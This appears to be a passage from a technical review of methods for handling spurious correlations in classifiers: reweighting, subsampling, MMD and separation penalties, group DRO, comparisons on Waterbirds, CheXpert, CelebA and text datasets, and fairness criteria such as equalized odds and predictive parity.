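By this measure, the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are equivalent to about 1,190 balanced ones after reweighting. Subsampling would leave 224 or 325 images, so reweighting appears to use the data better.

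The problem grows with the number of nuisances. Ten binary attributes and a binary label give 2,048 groups, or just over two Waterbirds images per group on average. Many groups would be empty, and reweighting cannot make up for a missing group. Schrouff and colleagues note that matching group sizes is feasible only when the label and nuisance have few values.

NuRD's classifier removes the need to count groups when the nuisance is an image, such as the border of a photograph, but the drawback shown in the table remains. The more accurately the border predicts the label, the larger the weights of the exceptions. If part of the bird is visible in the border, the classifier may predict the label almost perfectly. Overlap then practically fails, and the few exceptions dominate training.

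### Why weights fade in networks that fit every example

Importance weights matter most when a model can't fit every training example, because they determine which errors count most. Large neural networks can often fit every example, which removes the tradeoff between errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether the weights still have an effect in such networks.

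In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 images, with one class given up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, but the weights clearly had little lasting effect. Even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, the weights did not meaningfully change the share of each class in the predictions.

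The explanation lies in how the usual loss behaves once every example is on the correct side of the boundary. Let m be an example's margin for weights of a fixed size. Training can keep lowering the loss by scaling the network's outputs up by a growing factor s. The logistic loss of an example with weight u is then approximately

u e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (log u)/s))

A weight of u therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by (log u)/s. For a weight of 5, this is 0.16 when s = 10 and 0.016 when s = 100. As s grows, the effect disappears, and training approaches the boundary with the largest minimum margin. That boundary depends only on where the training examples are. Soudry and colleagues proved this earlier for linear models. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account that extends to non-linear networks under certain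 assumptions.

Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, partly restores the effect of the weights, since it stops s from growing without limit. The effect then depends on the strength of the regularization, which they saw no principled way to choose. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not restore the effect. Stopping early preserves it. When they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but people usually train BERT on such a task for only 3 or 4. So the problem may not arise in short fine-tuning runs.

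In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained all their models with weights that made each group (a combination of label and nuisance) count equally, rather than just each class. They simulated 3,000 examples, with label and nuisance matching in 90% of them, and made the nuisance features much less noisy than the core features. The lowest error on the worst group was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training examples. In much larger models, that error levelled off at about 55%, although the average error fell. The same pattern appeared on photographs, including the Waterbirds dataset.

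Their explanation resembles the one Puli and colleagues gave for shortcuts under ERM. A model that relies on the nuisance has to memorize only the exceptions, while one that relies on a noisy core feature must memorize a share of all the examples. When exceptions are rare, relying on the nuisance therefore requires less memorization, however heavily the exceptions are weighted. They prove that the worst-group error is at least ⅔ in a linear version of the problem, but only when the exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples.

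Subsampling discards most of the common cases, which removes the reason to prefer the nuisance, because a model that relies on it must now memorize half of the remaining examples. With subsampled data, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. In theory, upsampling lacks this advantage because copies add no new points and so don't move the maximum-margin boundary. The better choice can depend on the model, since reweighting uses more of the data but subsampling still works in a network that fits every training example.

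### What later work found

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative results to methods that keep changing the weights during training, including versions of distributionally robust optimization, which focuses on the worst-off groups. In large enough models, these methods all end up close to ERM. Regularization does not help if it is too weak to noticeably affect the fit to the training data.

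*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes changing the loss instead. If the loss of a correctly classified example with margin m falls like 1/m^α rather than exponentially, multiplying all the margins by s divides every example's loss by s^α. The weights then keep their relative influence however long training continues. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, again found that with the standard loss, the effect of the weights fades during training.

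Penalties can have the same problem. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) consider two sources of data in which a core feature always has the same relation to the label, while a spurious feature has strength θ₁ = 1 in one source and θ₂ in the other. They prove that in some high-dimensional problems of this kind, every method that fits all the training examples with some margin will, with high probability, have an error of at least 50% for some spurious-feature strength θ between −1 and 1. There is a classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious feature, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the others that fit.

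The theorem holds even for two sources of equal size, but this is not the same as joint balancing. With equal sizes, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, so the spurious feature still predicts the label in the combined data. This excludes θ₂ = −1, where the two correlations cancel. The theorem covers every value of θ₂ only if one source is at least about 4,600 times smaller than the other. It is therefore compatible with the success of subsampling.

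In simulations with 800 examples from one source and 100 from the other, IRM, an MMD penalty and three other methods beat ERM when the input had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew and the models began to fit every training example, all five methods became about as bad as ERM. This is probably because a model that classifies every training example correctly already has the same training error in every group, so a penalty on those errors has nothing left to correct.

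Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They train a separate classifier for each source on half of the data, then use the other half to choose two numbers that combine the classifiers under an invariance constraint. If the first classifier measures the core feature plus the spurious one, and the second measures the core feature plus half the spurious one, then twice the second minus the first leaves only the core feature. Because the second stage fits only two numbers, it cannot memorize its data. On Waterbirds, adding the constraint at this stage reduced the difference in missed detections between backgrounds by an average of 20%, regardless of model size.

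### What a penalty adds to balanced data

If the conditions of Corollary 4.3 hold, training an ideal learner on balanced data gives the best risk-invariant predictor. Makar and colleagues argue that a penalty is still useful because it reduces the number of examples needed to find that predictor.

Most regularizers, such as a limit on the size of the parameters, make a model less likely to fit noise but may also rule out the best predictor. Their Proposition 3 states that, in their anticausal setting, an MMD penalty under p⊥ does not rule out the best risk-invariant predictor. That predictor is independent of the nuisance under p⊥, so its MMD is zero and even the strictest penalty allows it. This result depends on balancing, since the same predictor has a positive MMD in correlated data.

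Propositions 4 and 5 give the linear-model bounds used in the earlier example, where the penalty reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 2.8. A weaker penalty might not lower the bound at all, because the limit on the MMD in that example has to be below half the distance between the average inputs for the two nuisance values. The gain is largest when the nuisance is conspicuous and consistent, such as a background that fills most of the picture and varies little within each type.

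Weighting data with 90% agreement also reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 2.8, so the penalty in the example would roughly offset that loss, though both figures are rough. The argument also predicts that the penalty will help even when the label and nuisance were never correlated. Makar and colleagues found this on images of birds with clean backgrounds, but with noisier background photographs the penalty brought no clear advantage.

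## Experiments that compare penalties with reweighting and resampling

If balancing accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training (ERM), a penalty may not be worth the extra work. NuRD's experiments did not separate the effect of balancing from that of the penalty. A fair test trains the same network on the same task with ERM, with balanced or reweighted data, with a penalty, and with both. Few studies include all four, but in those that include at least some of them, balancing consistently helped, while penalties on their own were unreliable. Adding a penalty to balancing usually helped further, though often by only a point or two.

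### Birds on changing backgrounds

Makar and colleagues made their own version of Waterbirds from photographs of gulls and warblers. For the backgrounds, they picked 500 photographs of easily recognizable land or water and produced 19,000 variants by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. In the training data, the bird matched its background 90% of the time. They fine-tuned the same image network with each method and tested it at a range of match rates. They repeated this 20 times with new splits and new pairings of birds and backgrounds.

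The score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The weighted MMD penalty did best, especially when the test data differed most from the training data. Among the main baselines without an MMD penalty, the network trained with weights alone did best, ahead of ERM and a version trained on randomly flipped and rotated images.

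They then removed parts of their method to see which mattered. Taking the weights out of the loss and the penalty worsened the results most. Choosing the settings by first discarding models whose MMD differed significantly from zero made a smaller difference. A strictly enforced penalty with no weights at any stage gave fairly stable but poor predictions.

Further tests supported the conjecture that the penalty computed within each label performs worse because it splits the batch. With batches of 16 images, models trained with this penalty were far less accurate than those trained with the weighted penalty, and their AUROC varied more between runs at every batch size.

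### Pneumonia, with sex as the nuisance

The second experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The training data left out many of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets. REx is an earlier method that penalizes differences in loss between groups.

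| Method | Sex unrelated to pneumonia | Data like the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weights only | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| MMD within each label, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Marginal MMD, no weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| REx | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised the AUROC under shift from 0.69 to 0.75, a difference of about three standard errors. The evidence that weights alone beat ERM is weaker, because the ERM runs varied so much that the difference of 0.07 is only one standard error.

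The ERM baseline also looks too weak. ERM should do best on data like its training set, but it scored only 0.71 there, while ranking the patients by sex alone would score about 0.86. The network apparently had not learned the shortcut reliably. This may be partly because training lasted only 10 passes through the data, although the weighted network scored 0.86 after the same number of passes. The comparison with weights alone is therefore more informative than the comparison with ERM.

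The two columns also show how much each model still depends on sex. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each label, so a model that satisfies separation would have the same AUROC in both columns. The AUROC dropped by 0.02 with the within-label penalty, 0.10 with weights and MMD together, and 0.17 with weights alone. The combination was more accurate than the within-label penalty even after its drop, but the correlation in this test only fell to zero, and reversing it might have changed the ranking.

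### Tests with the correlation reversed

Makar and D'Amour ran that test on 21,232 CheXpert X-rays from patients who either clearly had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. In training, 30% of the patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. They built six test sets in which the share of women among the sick, and of men among the healthy, ranged from 10% to 95%.

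With 50 passes through the data, ERM had the highest AUROC on data like the training set but lost its lead quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed, as theory predicts. The weighted MMD penalty did worse than both ERM and the within-label penalty near the training distribution, but did best on the test sets furthest from it. The model trained with the unweighted marginal penalty used sex in the opposite direction, like the linear model that treated grass as evidence against a cow.

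They also checked whether separation and risk invariance go together in practice. They measured risk invariance by the difference between a model's highest and lowest loss over the six test sets. For separation, they computed the gap between the average predictions for women and men within each of the two diagnosis groups and used the larger gap. Models with smaller gaps also had more constant losses. Demographic parity predicted risk invariance poorly. The unweighted marginal penalty brought the overall average predictions for women and men closer together than the weighted penalty did, but it produced losses that varied more.

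The weighted penalty came closer to achieving separation than the penalty that enforces it directly. Small groups again seem to be the reason, since an average batch of 64 contains only 2 men with pneumonia and 4 or 5 healthy women. When Makar and D'Amour measured the within-label MMD on training, validation and test data, the training value was a less reliable guide to the test value for models trained with the direct penalty. The weighted penalty also gave more similar MMD values for the two diagnoses.

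The experiments suggest comparing the within-label MMD on the training data with that on the validation data. If the two differ a lot, the weighted penalty may be the better choice, unless some of its weights are very large.

The study has no model that uses weights without a penalty, so it compares penalties only with one another and not with balancing. Its error bars come from resampling the test set 1,000 times, so they don't capture differences between training runs. The number of trained models, 30, equals the number of settings searched, so each setting probably had only one run.

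### Equal odds without accuracy

Schrouff and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to compare balancing the data against adding a penalty. The label is blond hair and the nuisance is perceived gender. About half of the women in their data are blond, but only about 7% of the men. They trained one model on a balanced sample of 4,096 images and another on a balanced sample after pre-training on ImageNet, a large general image collection. They trained a third on the original data with a within-label MMD penalty. They tested all the models on balanced data.

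| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Gender recovered from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 | 86.8% |
| ERM, balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 | 70.9% |
| Pre-trained, balanced data | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 | 74.0% |
| MMD penalty, original data | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 | 63.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the equalized-odds gap, which means that the model was about equally accurate for blond men and blond women. But its worst-group accuracy was 14.6%, so it must have missed most blond people of both sexes. A model that always answers "not blond" would also have a gap of zero. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because most people in the photographs are not blond. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

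Balancing left a larger gap between men and women but produced a far more useful classifier, so a fairness or invariance score should always appear next to worst-group accuracy. Balancing's 36-percentage-point advantage over ERM is too large to be noise. The further 5 points from pre-training are less certain because the test set has only 400 images, with at most 100 in the smallest group.

Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the penalty failed because another attribute is related to both hair colour and gender. This would fit their green-cross experiment, where a separation penalty also reduced worst-group accuracy. They found no single recorded attribute strongly linked to hair colour in the balanced data, but several weak links could add up. The shortage of blond men may also have made the within-label penalty unreliable. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.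 The CelebA comparison also does not include a penalty on balanced data, the combination that did best on the X-rays.

### Text from different sources

The case for using balancing alone goes back at least to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022). Schrouff and colleagues cite it as evidence that balancing can match more complex methods and that reweighting gives more variable results than other ways of balancing.

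*DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports similar results for text. Its main tests use three tasks in which the source of a text is the nuisance: finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and detecting hate speech. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. The two labels were equally common throughout, as were the two sources. Each method ran with 16 random settings and then five times with the best one. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data for some of the 18 methods.

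| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Subsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| Adversary | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Adversary conditional on the label | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |

The two simplest methods had the highest averages. LISA was next at 62%. It trains on blends of two examples and also uses a form of balanced sampling. The general pattern was the same on three other datasets, where the nuisance attribute was sex, race or text genre instead of the source.

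In their usual form, the MMD penalty and the plain adversary both push towards marginal independence rather than separation, so their poor results are not surprising. But this mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the conditional adversary does target separation and did no better than ERM on average.

The test conditions also favoured subsampling, which keeps 40% of the data when the source and the label agree in 80% of cases, but far less when the correlation is stronger. The models with penalties were trained on correlated data, because each batch had equal numbers from both sources but not equal numbers of each label within a source. The experiments therefore did not test what a penalty would add when the data are balanced. Even the best methods classified fewer than half the cases correctly in the worst group of the mortality task.

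### Adding a penalty to a reweighting method

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested whether a penalty adds anything to methods that already reweight or balance the data. For C labels and a representation with d coordinates, their penalty is

(1/C) Σ_y ‖m(y, 1) − m(y, 0)‖² / d

where m(y, z) is the average representation of the training examples with label y and nuisance z. This is weaker than separation because it compares only averages. It has a simple way of dealing with rare groups, which is to use a running average from earlier batches when the current batch has fewer than two examples of a group. Such a stored average does not itself produce a training signal, and it can be out of date.

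The experiments add the penalty to ERM and to five other methods, including last-layer retraining on group-balanced data and group DRO. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The table gives average worst-group accuracy over three runs. In UrbanCars, the label is whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the label.

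| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 79.0% | 56.7% |
| ERM with penalty | 54.6% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 91.3% | 78.1% |
| Last-layer retraining with penalty | 81.9% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 88.8% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 89.9% | 87.5% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, both balancing methods beat the penalty alone, and the penalty added less than two points to them. On UrbanCars, the penalty alone beat both balancing methods, and combining it with group DRO gave the best result. UrbanCars has two nuisances, so the data splits into more groups, which may make balancing harder. However, the paper lists identical values for group DRO's average and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, so one set may be a copying error.

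Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, also combine a penalty with group DRO. They motivate it with a formula for the error of the worst group, which in the usual case is

Φ(s/2 − c/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity s measures how strongly the last layer relies on the average difference between nuisance groups with the same label. The quantity c measures how strongly it relies on the average difference between labels with the same nuisance. If s is 1 and c is 3, the error is 16%. Halving s would lower it to 11%. Training therefore penalizes s and rewards c.

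Their most informative test uses coloured digits and varies how strongly colour and label are correlated in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In its last row, one of the rare groups is missing from the training data.

| Correlation in training | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
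| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 45.4% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group missing | 9.7% | 16.3% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

The penalty makes almost no difference up to a correlation of 90%. At 99%, it adds 17 points to group DRO and nearly 11 to resampling, though the resampling results varied widely. This fits the theory, since balancing becomes less efficient as the exceptions become rarer. The penalty uses the few exceptions only to estimate an average difference, which takes less data than learning a whole classifier.

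The gain with a missing group is more surprising, because one label then occurs in only one colour and we cannot learn from the data how it looks in the other colour. The second label still occurs in both colours, so the penalty can measure the effect of colour for that label. This helps if colour changes the representations of both labels in much the same way, which is plausible for coloured digits but may not be true of photographs or medical data.

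In Park and colleagues' main comparison, the combination matched or exceeded every other method on six standard datasets. Its lead over group DRO was 0.5 to 3.4 points on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it scored 91.2%, compared with 78.6% for group DRO and 77.7% for resampling. But Park and colleagues took both Waterbirds baseline figures from an earlier paper. Deng and colleagues got 88.8% with group DRO, which would reduce the lead from 12.6 points to 2.4.

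### Reusing the representation

Worst-group accuracy measures the whole classifier, but other people may reuse only its representation. Deng and colleagues tested such reuse on CelebA by freezing each trained network and fitting a new last layer to the original, correlated data. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as for ERM (40.0%), so group DRO's representation offered little protection once the last layer was replaced.

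With the penalty added to group DRO, the new last layer reached 64.1%, and a linear classifier recovered the person's sex from the representation 72.2% of the time, down from 92.5%. This is the clearest advantage of a penalty over reweighting in these experiments, but it depended heavily on the method. For the network trained with last-layer retraining, the penalty raised the result only from 42.2% to 44.4%.

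The protection is also easy to undo. When Deng and colleagues continued training the whole network with ERM for 30 more passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4% for group DRO with the penalty, hardly better than the 42.6% without it. Last-layer retraining with the penalty kept 63.5%, compared with 43.7% without it, but that result varied widely between runs.

The penalty can also remove information that another task needs. The networks trained on hair colour were frozen and used to predict whether a person was smiling. The penalty made the result worse for three of the six methods, although it improved worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO.

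### How tuning and group labels affect the comparison

Differences between studies are often larger than differences between methods. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment to 79.0% in Deng and colleagues' work. A gain of two points over a baseline from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings and when to stop training. In one test by Deng and colleagues, a strong penalty combined with a reweighting method gave a worst-group accuracy of 0% at the training step with the best average accuracy, and 73.9% at the step with the best worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and on CelebA with hair colour as the label, they chose by worst-group accuracy, and the penalty added between 0.5 and 1.7 points to group DRO. On UrbanCars and a version of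 CelebA, both of which have two nuisances, they chose by average accuracy, and the penalty added about 13 points. The larger gains could be due to the additional nuisance or to the way they chose the training step. If the choice of training step is responsible, better tuning of group DRO might achieve much the same result without a penalty.

The X-ray comparison by Makar and colleagues has a similar problem. They searched nine settings for each MMD method but only three for the models without a penalty. They also used their two-step selection only for the MMD methods and chose the others by validation accuracy. In the bird experiment, the weighted penalty still beat the unweighted versions when selected in the standard way. They report no such check for the X-rays, so the gain of 0.06 over weights alone may be partly due to the selection method.

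Selecting models by worst-group accuracy on data like the training set works better than selecting by average accuracy, but it is still unreliable. In the text experiments, runs of the same method with equal worst-group accuracy on such data could differ widely when the correlation was reversed. The strength of the correlation in the test data predicted performance much better. As it moved away from its training value, worst-group accuracy under ERM fell almost linearly, with a linear fit explaining between 86% and 97% of the variation. Testing a model at several correlation strengths therefore provides more information than a single worst-group score.

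Methods also differ in how many nuisance labels they need. The MMD penalties, group DRO and the penalty in *BiasFlow* need a label for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs labels only for a smaller held-out set. Deng and colleagues therefore warn that when their penalty improves a method that uses no nuisance labels, part of the gain may come from the extra labels.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) includes one method that aligns representations without nuisance labels in training. The method uses an ERM model to find examples that have the same label but probably differ in the nuisance, and trains the network to represent them similarly. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.8%, about the same as last-layer retraining on balanced data (88.3%). Its accuracy was lower than retraining's on Waterbirds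 (88.5% compared with 92.9%) and much lower in detecting toxic comments (68.9% compared with 81.8%).

Ye and colleagues propose a method that uses no nuisance labels and gives more weight to examples that an ERM model misclassifies, in proportion to the model's uncertainty. On a CheXpert task with groups based on race and sex, its worst-group accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 72.7% for last-layer retraining and 22.0% for ERM. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% under ERM to about 79% under both the proposed method and last-layer retraining. Both methods also balance the labels during retraining, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to race or sex.

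## Equalized odds, predictive parity and the choice between them

When the nuisance Z is a person's race or sex, the independence conditions become fairness criteria. Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants would repay a loan. Under equalized odds, which is separation applied to predictions, the approval rate among applicants who would repay is the same in every group, and so is the rate among those who would default. Under predictive parity, which is sufficiency applied to predictions, applicants with the same decision or score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. If 70% of the men with a certain score repay, so do 70% of the women with that score.

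An applicant who knows they would repay will probably care most about equalized odds, while a loan officer who sees only the score has more reason to care about predictive parity.

### How base rates pull the two apart

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a bank loan. Half of group A would repay, but only a fifth of group B would. In both groups the bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds.

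| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and would default | 50 | 80 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 89% | 67% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 18% | 5% |

An approval is right less often in group B because more of its members would default, so the same 10% error rate produces more bad loans. In general,

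false-positive rate = true-positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where p is the base rate (the share of the group with Y = 1) and v is the share of positive predictions that are right. To raise v to 89% in group B and still approve 160 good applicants, the bank could approve only 20 of the group's 800 would-be defaulters. The false-positive rate would then be 2.5% in group B and 10% in group A.

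This would make only an approval mean the same in both groups. If a refusal also had to mean the same, the bank could approve only about 26 people in group B and would turn away 89% of its good applicants. Predictive parity therefore makes more sense as a requirement for a score than for a yes-or-no decision.

The bank could replace its decisions with probabilities of repayment, which would be 89% or 18% in group A and 67% or 5% in group B. These probabilities satisfy sufficiency but violate separation, as the incompatibility proof implies. Among applicants who would repay, the average probability is 75% in group A and 54% in group B.

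### The case for equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, if the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, while equalized odds always allows one.

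Their main argument is that equalized odds shifts the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the decision maker. Without it, a bank that knows little about a small group can refuse loans to most of the group, including creditworthy applicants, at almost no cost to itself. Under equalized odds, the bank's decisions for everyone can be no more accurate than its decisions for the group it predicts worst. Poor prediction then costs the bank money, and the bank, unlike the applicants, can collect better data.

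"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also defines a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. It fits cases where the main wrong is denying a benefit to someone who qualifies.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that sufficiency protects anyone, because a score can satisfy it by using all the information group membership provides. A bank that scored everyone at their group's average, 50% in group A and 20% in group B, would satisfy sufficiency perfectly.

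### The case for predictive parity

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) recounts that journalists at ProPublica found different false-positive rates for Black and white defendants. The organization behind the scores replied that the difference arose because the scores were calibrated by race, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

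Both observations can be true. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the data in which the recorded rate of reoffending is 52.9% for Black defendants and 40.0% for white defendants. By the formula above, a tool with the same true-positive rate and the same v for both groups would have a false-positive rate 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

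Defenders of calibration can cite the miscalibrated medical risk scores described in *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (Shui, Xu et al., 2022). Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and hospitals that relied on these scores referred more white patients to specialists. A doctor could have corrected for this only by reading the score differently for each race.

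Ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency anyway, and Liu and colleagues put a bound on how far a model can fall short of it. They define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between the share of positive cases at a given score and the share at that score within a person's own group. For the squared loss, they prove

sufficiency gap ≤ 4 √(L(f) − L*)

where L(f) is the model's expected loss and L* is the loss of the best predictor that knows both the input and the group. The bound is loose, since guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires an excess loss below 0.00016. It also helps little if the group matters for the prediction and the input does not reveal it.

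In practice the sufficiency gap was often small. They trained logistic regression on census data from 48,842 people to predict who earned over $50,000. Even without race and sex as inputs, the confidence intervals for the groups overlapped at every level of the score. More training data reduced the sufficiency gap but not the separation gap. This agrees with another of their theorems, which shows that a nearly optimal model must violate separation if base rates differ between groups and the outcome is partly unpredictable.

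The result weakens the case for sufficiency as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard only where one would expect unconstrained learning to be fair anyway. Someone who thinks an accurate model trained on the available data could still be unjust needs a different standard.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers in a group do not default, and calculated the best thresholds under each rule.

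| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each racial group, no fairness rule | 100% |
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable rules, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to get loans than other applicants who would not default. Equalized odds cost the lender over twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from predicting white applicants' behaviour more accurately.

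When two groups have different base rates, demographic parity forces errors that better data cannot remove. If the bank approves the same share q of both groups, its error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's base rate. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the base rates, which is 30 percentage points in the example. The decisions in the table have error rates of 15% for group A and 12% for group B. Their total of 27 points is lower than any classifier that satisfies demographic parity can achieve, even with perfect information. Zhao and colleagues cite the general form of this bound, which applies to any classifier built on a representation that is independent of the group.

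Equalized odds also lowers accuracy on the training distribution. But in the anticausal tasks that Makar and D'Amour study, the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds, and it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ (their Proposition 3). If a predictor must already be risk-invariant, also requiring equalized odds therefore doesn't reduce its performance further, but requiring demographic parity does when base rates differ.

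This argument is stronger for X-rays than for loans. Income and debts affect repayment rather than the other way round, so lending is largely a causal task and the theorem does not apply. A lender that serves one stable population also has no use for risk invariance, so it loses profit without benefiting from the invariance.

### The same numbers under different causes

Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that no test based on scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish. In one, the useful feature is a consequence of the outcome and is related to group membership only through the outcome. The most accurate score then adds a bonus for belonging to the favoured group, which looks like profiling. Equalized odds removes this bonus.

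In the other situation, wealth determines the chance of repayment and the groups differ in wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth alone. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must subtract points from the richer group and add points to the poorer one, so two people with equal wealth and equal chances of repayment get different scores. One may support this as affirmative action, but it needs a different justification than removing profiling does. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat their criterion as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

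If the causes are known, they can help to choose a criterion. Anthis and Veitch start from counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance with a protected attribute as the nuisance. They argue that this matches American law better than a comparison of group averages does. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), for example, the Supreme Court did not accept a racial disparity in death sentences as sufficient evidence of discrimination. Under their assumptions, which include faithfulness and a purely spurious correlation, counterfactual fairness corresponds to a different group criterion for each source of bias:

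| Source of the link between group and label | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes by one group more often | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social status both affect who has a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the input | Financial records and group both affect who uses a bank | Predictive parity |

The approach requires agreement on what the counterfactual means. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant's white counterpart would have been born to white parents, and whether those parents would have lived in the same neighbourhood, but leave both questions open. Makar and D'Amour avoid these questions by using risk invariance, which gives no guarantee to a particular person.

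### When the recorded label is biased

Equalized odds and predictive parity both assume the recorded label is correct. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods will reoffend. A model flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 10% of those who won't, so it flags 380 people in each neighbourhood and satisfies both conditions. But police record every offence in the first neighbourhood and only a random half of those in the second.

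| Measured from police records | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded offence | 400 | 200 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 27.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 42% |

An auditor using these records would conclude that the model violates both conditions and is too harsh on the lightly policed neighbourhood. Training on the records with a separation penalty would wrongly push the model towards flagging relatively more people where the police are most active. An auditor testing for demographic parity, which ignores the label, would correctly pass the original model.

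This is measurement error, one of the biases that Anthis and Veitch simulated in census data. Their counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than a model that used the attribute when tested on the corrupted labels (77.0% against 82.8%), but more accurate on the true labels (82.0% against 80.3%). A model trained on the true labels reached 86.7% on them. They have no theorem that guarantees such an improvement, because the training data never includes the true labels.

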